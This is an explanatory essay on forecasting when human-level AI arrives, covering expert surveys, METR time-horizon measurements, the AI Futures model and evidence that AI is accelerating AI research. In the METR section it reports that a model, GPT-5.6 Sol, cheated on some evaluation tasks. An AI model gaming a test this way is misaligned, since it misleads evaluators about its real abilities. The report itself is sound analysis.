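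People don't always revise so quickly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone answered the same question on the same day. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's uncertainty about their own forecasts.

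Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. An AI that can do the work of AI researchers may help build a better AI, which does that work even faster. Patel expects AI to match the best of those researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field soon after. Erdil has long been skeptical of this kind of runaway progress because research also needs experiments and computing power, which AI cannot supply just by thinking faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

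Forecasters also disagree about how well AI's success in mathematics predicts its success in other work. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can practice on millions of problems and learn at once whether it was right. Nobody can check a hiring decision or a business plan that way, and the results may take years to appear. Someone who thinks the same methods will soon work for both has reason to expect human-level AI by 2030, while someone who thinks work that is hard to check needs a different kind of learning can accept that AI is proving new theorems and still expect human-level AI in 2045.

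### Whose dates deserve more weight?

People inside AI companies have seen models that nobody else has, and their recent forecasts have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. In October 2026 Todd compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, AI experts too cautious, and superforecasters even more cautious. If a leader said something would happen in six months, Todd writes, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

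The same rule would extend the upper limit of Amodei's January 2025 forecast from three years to nine, or to the end of 2033. But Todd based the rule on a year and a half of unusually fast progress, and it may not work over a decade. His comparison is also informal, and he himself argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

Company leaders have an incentive to predict early dates because they have products to sell and investors to impress. Their employees may be more candid, but people who think AGI is decades away are less likely to join a company that is trying to build it. Insiders can also predict their models' abilities correctly but misjudge how soon AI will be able to do other people's jobs, because they know far more about AI than about accounting or law.

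Superforecasters have no such stake, and they earned the name by being accurate. Some finished in the top 2% of a large tournament on world events, and others have a certificate from the forecasting company Good Judgment. They also check the exact terms of a question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. He noticed that the institute behind the prize waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution, and he gave only a 2% chance by 2027. That forecast may well score as a success, even if the Navier-Stokes solution of September 2026 is correct.

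Mayland gave a 40% probability for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the other superforecasters. He was influenced most by Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. If the Navier-Stokes solution holds up, Hassabis was about right on the timing, although OpenAI found the solution first. In that case, Mayland also did better than his colleagues because he took an insider seriously.

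Superforecasters seem to do worse when a field changes faster than its history suggests. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in the 2022 tournament, where their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later, but less cautious in LEAP's eighth wave, where it was three years earlier.

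In a broad panel like LEAP, one person's enthusiasm or stubbornness hardly affects the median. Its members' knowledge of fields other than AI also helps with a question about every office job in the economy. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

LEAP's experts have underestimated progress in AI itself, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, but Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. In 2025 only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030, and by September 2026 the top score was 94%. Todd, who is on the panel, calls his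 own answers "rushed", and others may also have had little time for each question.

Another reason to be wary of broad surveys is that their answer has stayed near the middle of the century for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, using a definition that was easier to meet than those in later surveys. Those experts may have been right, but 2050 is also a comfortable answer for someone who thinks AGI is possible and has not worked out a date.

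For predictions about the next two or three years, people close to the technology have earned more trust than LEAP, provided one adds some delay to their dates. Their advantage is less clear for human-level AI, since no group has a record of predicting when machines will be able to do nearly every kind of office work. LEAP's date of 2050 is probably later than its own members would now give, because they chose it before the autumn's advances in mathematics, which came much sooner than most experts had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by asking them again.

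## How do forecasters turn measured AI progress into a date?

LEAP asked people for a date, while other forecasters start from a measurement. They plot how AI has improved, extend the trend, and work out when it will reach a level they think corresponds to some milestone. Anyone can then check the steps and see which ones are guesses.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the best-known measurement, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses an AI's ability as the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks the AI can complete.

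### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

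An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it work through many steps, then attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates, which are high on short tasks and low on long ones. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. Suppose that an invented model has an h of 12 hours and a k of 1. Its chance of success is 92% on a one-hour task, 80% on a three-hour task and 50% on a 12-hour task. Its horizon is therefore 12 hours at 50% success but only three hours at 80%, so a horizon means little without the success rate.

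Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an AI with a three-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for three hours. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

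In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June, because it cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

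### Extending the trend

Forecasters turn a time horizon into a date by counting doublings. Going from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes measured in May 2026 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, or doubling in less than four months. The 80% horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 at four months per doubling, or in late February 2027 at seven.

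LEAP's panelists gave much later dates for the same mark. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Most of the survey took place before METR published the Mythos result, when the record was 1.5 hours, but the timing explains little of the difference, because doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would still have reached eight hours in September 2027.

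The experts' short-term forecast doesn't fit their date of 2030 well either. They expected the record to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have passed eight hours in autumn 2027. They may have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure it. Mythos came close to their end-of-year figure more than seven months early.

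An indirect estimate suggests that AI passed the eight-hour mark by September 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes a method for converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. The method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. That would require three doublings in about four months, so the conversion may well be too generous.

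*METR Time Horizons* includes a forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. But people who simply extended trends have also been too cautious. In March 2025, Todd extended trends to estimate what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, and in October 2026 he judged his figures too low.

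Extending a trend also assumes that each doubling in task length is about equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, so the finding casts more doubt on growth rates from earlier years than on the latest ones.

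Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that mean the same amount everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" may therefore describe the measure more than the AI. Measures can also differ on whether progress has sped up. OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text show a break from the earlier trend, while two broader capability indexes don't. One hypothesis from METR researchers, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

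### Test tasks and real work

METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon might not be able to do a day's office work. To measure how long tasks take humans, it times people who are new to the project, and they are slower than experienced employees. Nearly all its tasks involve software. The tasks are also "cleaner" than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

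Tests on less tidy work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

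Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to estimate the gap between METR-style time horizons and those on real work. His figures imply that the 80% horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A forecaster can accept a gap that large and still expect rapid progress. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. If real work lags behind test tasks by a constant factor of 33, it is about five doublings behind, which is a delay of 20 months if the doubling time is four months and about three years if it is seven months.

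But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, the delay will get longer. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also discusses objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he examined and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

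Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Such measures are a better guide to when AI will replace programmers than to when it will replace managers or lawyers.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project has tried to get from these measurements to a date for AI that outperforms top experts. Its model simulates AI research in four steps:

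1. **Effective compute grows.** Effective compute combines the computing power that goes into training an AI with improvements in software. If a new method achieves the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled. Its growth depends on how many chips companies buy, how many researchers they hire and how much those researchers accomplish.
2. **AI takes over coding.** As effective compute grows, AI does a larger share of the programming involved in AI research, until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone.
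3. **AI takes over research judgment.** The group calls this ability "research taste". It includes choosing promising experiments and learning from the results. When AI is good enough at both coding and judgment, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. The group calls this milestone Superhuman AI Researcher.
4. **Progress feeds back on itself.** Better AI researchers raise effective compute faster, and the simulation continues to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and beyond.

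The model's date depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, which nobody can measure in advance. Until summer 2026, each forecaster in the group chose a time horizon that would amount to full automation of coding, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. The group had called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

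In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut affects the forecast date less than a change in the assumed doubling time would. If a year is 2,000 working hours, going from 3 hours 6 minutes to one year takes about 9.3 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, AI would reach the one-year horizon in mid-2029. Requiring three years would add only about six months, whereas a doubling time of seven months would move the one-year date to late 2031.

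Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028, earlier than a constant four-month doubling would give. The model lets doublings get faster over time. One argument for this is that someone who can complete a one-year project probably doesn't need many new skills to complete a two-year one. Another is that if AI eventually handles tasks of any length, its horizon has to become infinite, which would never happen if every doubling took the same amount of time. But past data do not show when doublings will speed up, or by how much, and forecasters who disagree about this can get very different dates from the same model.

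Critics object that full automation may not correspond to any finite time horizon. An AI could finish most year-long test projects and still be unable to work out what a client wants. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project largely conceded the point, writing that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It kept time horizons as one of three forecasting methods and gave the most weight to a new method.

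### Coding uplift and revenue

The new method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at regular intervals. In the simplest version, a forecaster needs only today's uplift, the doubling time, and the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo used 2, five months and 20, respectively.

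With those numbers, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
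| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

All the changed values come from the group's discussion. The group estimated the doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic employees, and 32 is the required uplift in the full model. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

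The surveys are the weakest part of this calculation. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The group replies that a constant bias would matter little because the calculation depends largely on how fast uplift grows. That is true of the doubling time, but an exaggerated starting value would still make the date too early.

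Experiments could eventually replace the surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work for eight hours on the same programming problem with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models on one task and did not measure how fast people would have been without AI.

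The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship, although they expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. They also guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

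All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

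### How the group's dates have moved

The group became well known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' (2025) *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates first coding and then AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they also gave some chance to dates many years away. Many readers mistook the year in the title for the group's central forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

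| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

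The rows use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. A superhuman coder is somewhat harder to achieve than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's forecast moved later by more than the two years shown between the first two rows. The November change is also larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone.

The April 2026 revision had several causes. METR introduced a larger set of tasks, new models kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

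The group also compares events with its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the overall figure of 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, and that uplift, by the group's own estimate, had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue suggests that customers find AI useful, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up research, and uplift is a closer measure of that.

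The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

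They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. They also ran their main model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. The date became later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those simulations than in most of the runs they had kept before.

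### Is the model responding to evidence or just following it?

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something surprising, and this group has moved its dates both earlier and later. It explains its changes, publishes its assumptions, and lets visitors to its website enter their own numbers. In December 2025 it moved its dates to 2029 and 2032, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had wanted to keep predicting 2027.

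A model that assigns less than 4% probability to what its users believe a few months later has not constrained their beliefs very much. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. Keeping only the simulations that match the new evidence makes the model agree with that evidence, but it doesn't fix whatever was wrong. Their November methods are also less independent than they look, because most rely on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic.

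METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were 1.3 and AI accounted for the same share of it, AI's contribution would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and most of the case for such a large revision would disappear. Outsiders cannot judge the size of the speed-up for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

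The forecasters have also often adjusted their model's results. In April 2025 the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he could not identify. In August 2026 the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was 70%, and Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecasts for the first time, lowered it to 60% for similar reasons. These adjustments are sensible, but they make the published dates expert opinions informed by a model, so how much to trust them depends on how much trust the forecasters have earned.

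Others who accepted METR's findings drew more cautious conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought many people were reacting to progress they should have noticed months earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected mainly to the group's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group gave a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In the AI Futures model, AI that matches the best AI researcher goes on to match the best lawyer, manager and scientist through more AI research. People who expect human-level AI later usually dispute this, because they think AI would first need data from those other fields, which could take years to collect. METR's assessment concerned the automation of AI research, so it is not evidence against their view.

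## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to bring human-level AI before 2030?

AI already does part of the work of building better AI. If this makes research faster, better models arrive sooner, take over more of the research and speed it up again. This loop could bring human-level AI within a few years. But a shortage of something AI labor can't supply, such as computing power for experiments, could stop the acceleration, leaving research faster than before but at a steady pace.

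Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labor, which increases total research effort, which produces still better AI. The loop speeds up only if all three steps are strong enough. Extra labor adds little to total effort if researchers are mostly waiting for experiments to finish, and extra effort improves AI only slightly if they have already found the easy improvements.

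### Why one slow step limits the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes five days of writing code and five days of choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. An AI that writes code instantly cuts the project from ten days to five, so research goes twice as fast. A better coding AI can't speed it up further, because there is no coding time left to save.

In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

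speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

An AI that does nearly all the work of research may speed it up far less than one that does all of it. Increasing the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

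The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. When code takes little effort to write, they can write more tests and analysis tools and waste fewer experiments. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and the mix were fixed, useful code could at most have doubled. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued from this that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. The argument holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

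### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development overall is METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic invited METR to do the study (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

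According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

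Other ways of analyzing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Some readers suspected that one very good model, Mythos, had produced the whole effect. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which is still a considerable acceleration.

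It is harder to say how much of this acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had also contributed in late 2025. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Anthropic may just have been late in benefiting from the same method, in which case AI assistance might explain little of its acceleration. This would also help explain the lower figure for all developers, since the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster pace.

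The public evidence can't rule out that AI is speeding up its own development enough to bring human-level AI before 2030. Anthropic's redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but Anthropic decided what to remove. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

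Even so, the assessment gave the public more information than Anthropic had. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but not yet twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

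### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works for METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts.

A model's ability comes from computing power and better training methods. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. In a common economic model where the two matter equally, research output is the square root of the product of labor and experimental computing power, so tripling output through labor alone takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets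 a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate for today to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly for its sample size and wording, and thought it provided little evidence about risk. People may also report that a task went faster when it was hardly worth doing. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value by asking about both in its own survey.

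Outside estimates from earlier in the year were far lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 in spring 2026. A rise from 1.6 to ten in about half a year would be extraordinary, even allowing for the difference between engineering and research as a whole. It seems at least as likely that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or that the square-root model is wrong. The estimate of ten also depends heavily on its starting point. If AI has made progress 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the first two steps give a labor speed-up of only about three.

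### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based these estimates on ratings from its own models. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the overall speedup could be larger.

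The growth from 1% to 26% is striking, but the remaining work may be harder to automate. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude still had large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose, but performed better on well-specified experiments. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

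OpenAI's figures show how uneven the automation is. Its paper *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Work like writing this code could become the slow half of the ten-day project. The overall rate also depends on which tasks employees choose to give the agents.

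OpenAI has also published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

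That does not mean AI research sped up sevenfold. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. Ordinary human work that was delayed and then combined with spare computing power could produce the same break. Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

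### From proofs to open-ended work

Mathematical results from 2026 are better evidence that AI can have original ideas. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a long-sought algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

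The claim that AI can only recombine what it has read is now much weaker. But mathematicians had stated these problems precisely, in some cases decades ago, and a computer can check a proof. Much of AI research is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a business plan. A training run ends in a score, so an AI can learn whether its idea worked, but the run may take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Some methods also help only in very large models, so a small, cheap experiment can give the wrong answer.

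Work that passes an automatic check can still be poor. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Progress may also depend on what companies train for. Epoch AI examined four measures in spring 2026, and three of the four showed acceleration. The fourth allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

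In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan center their case for slower change on a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will.

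Slow organizations could delay the invention of human-level AI as well as its use, because an AI may need to learn from inside hospitals, courts and businesses before it can do their work well, and those institutions can take years to let it in. One assumption in the AI Futures model is that more AI research would supply the missing abilities. This may be true, but nobody has shown it. Better AI researchers would still need some way to tell whether an AI had given a company good advice when the results take five years to arrive.

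### Experiments and computing power

Ege Erdil's doubts apply even to an AI that does research very well. A million excellent AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips and wait to test many of their ideas. If experiments take up half of the ten-day project and nothing can replace them, even perfect researchers would only double the speed.

Davidson, who takes the METR result at face value, replies that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of AI development without hitting a bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the most pessimistic bottleneck theories, but computing power could still become a limit later, which he always found more plausible. METR reported no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much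 sooner than he did before, but he thinks an intelligence explosion after that is far from inevitable.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can copy an AI researcher in minutes, but new data centers take years to plan and build. The main argument against computing power being a firm limit is that, as Kaplan also writes, better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in ability. A method that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many experiments on the chips it has. How long this can continue depends on how many such methods remain to be found, and past discoveries are a poor guide to that.

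### How much speed-up would 2030 need?

Whether the measured acceleration is enough depends on how far away human-level AI was to begin with. For example, two invented forecasters, Iris and Omar, could have disagreed about this in October 2025. Iris thought that human-level AI was eight years away at the pace of the time, and Omar thought it was 20.

| Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Iris's date | Omar's date |
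|---|---|---|
| The same | October 2033 | October 2045 |
| 1.4 times | Mid-2031 | Early 2040 |
| 2 times | October 2029 | October 2035 |
| 3 times | Mid-2028 | Mid-2032 |

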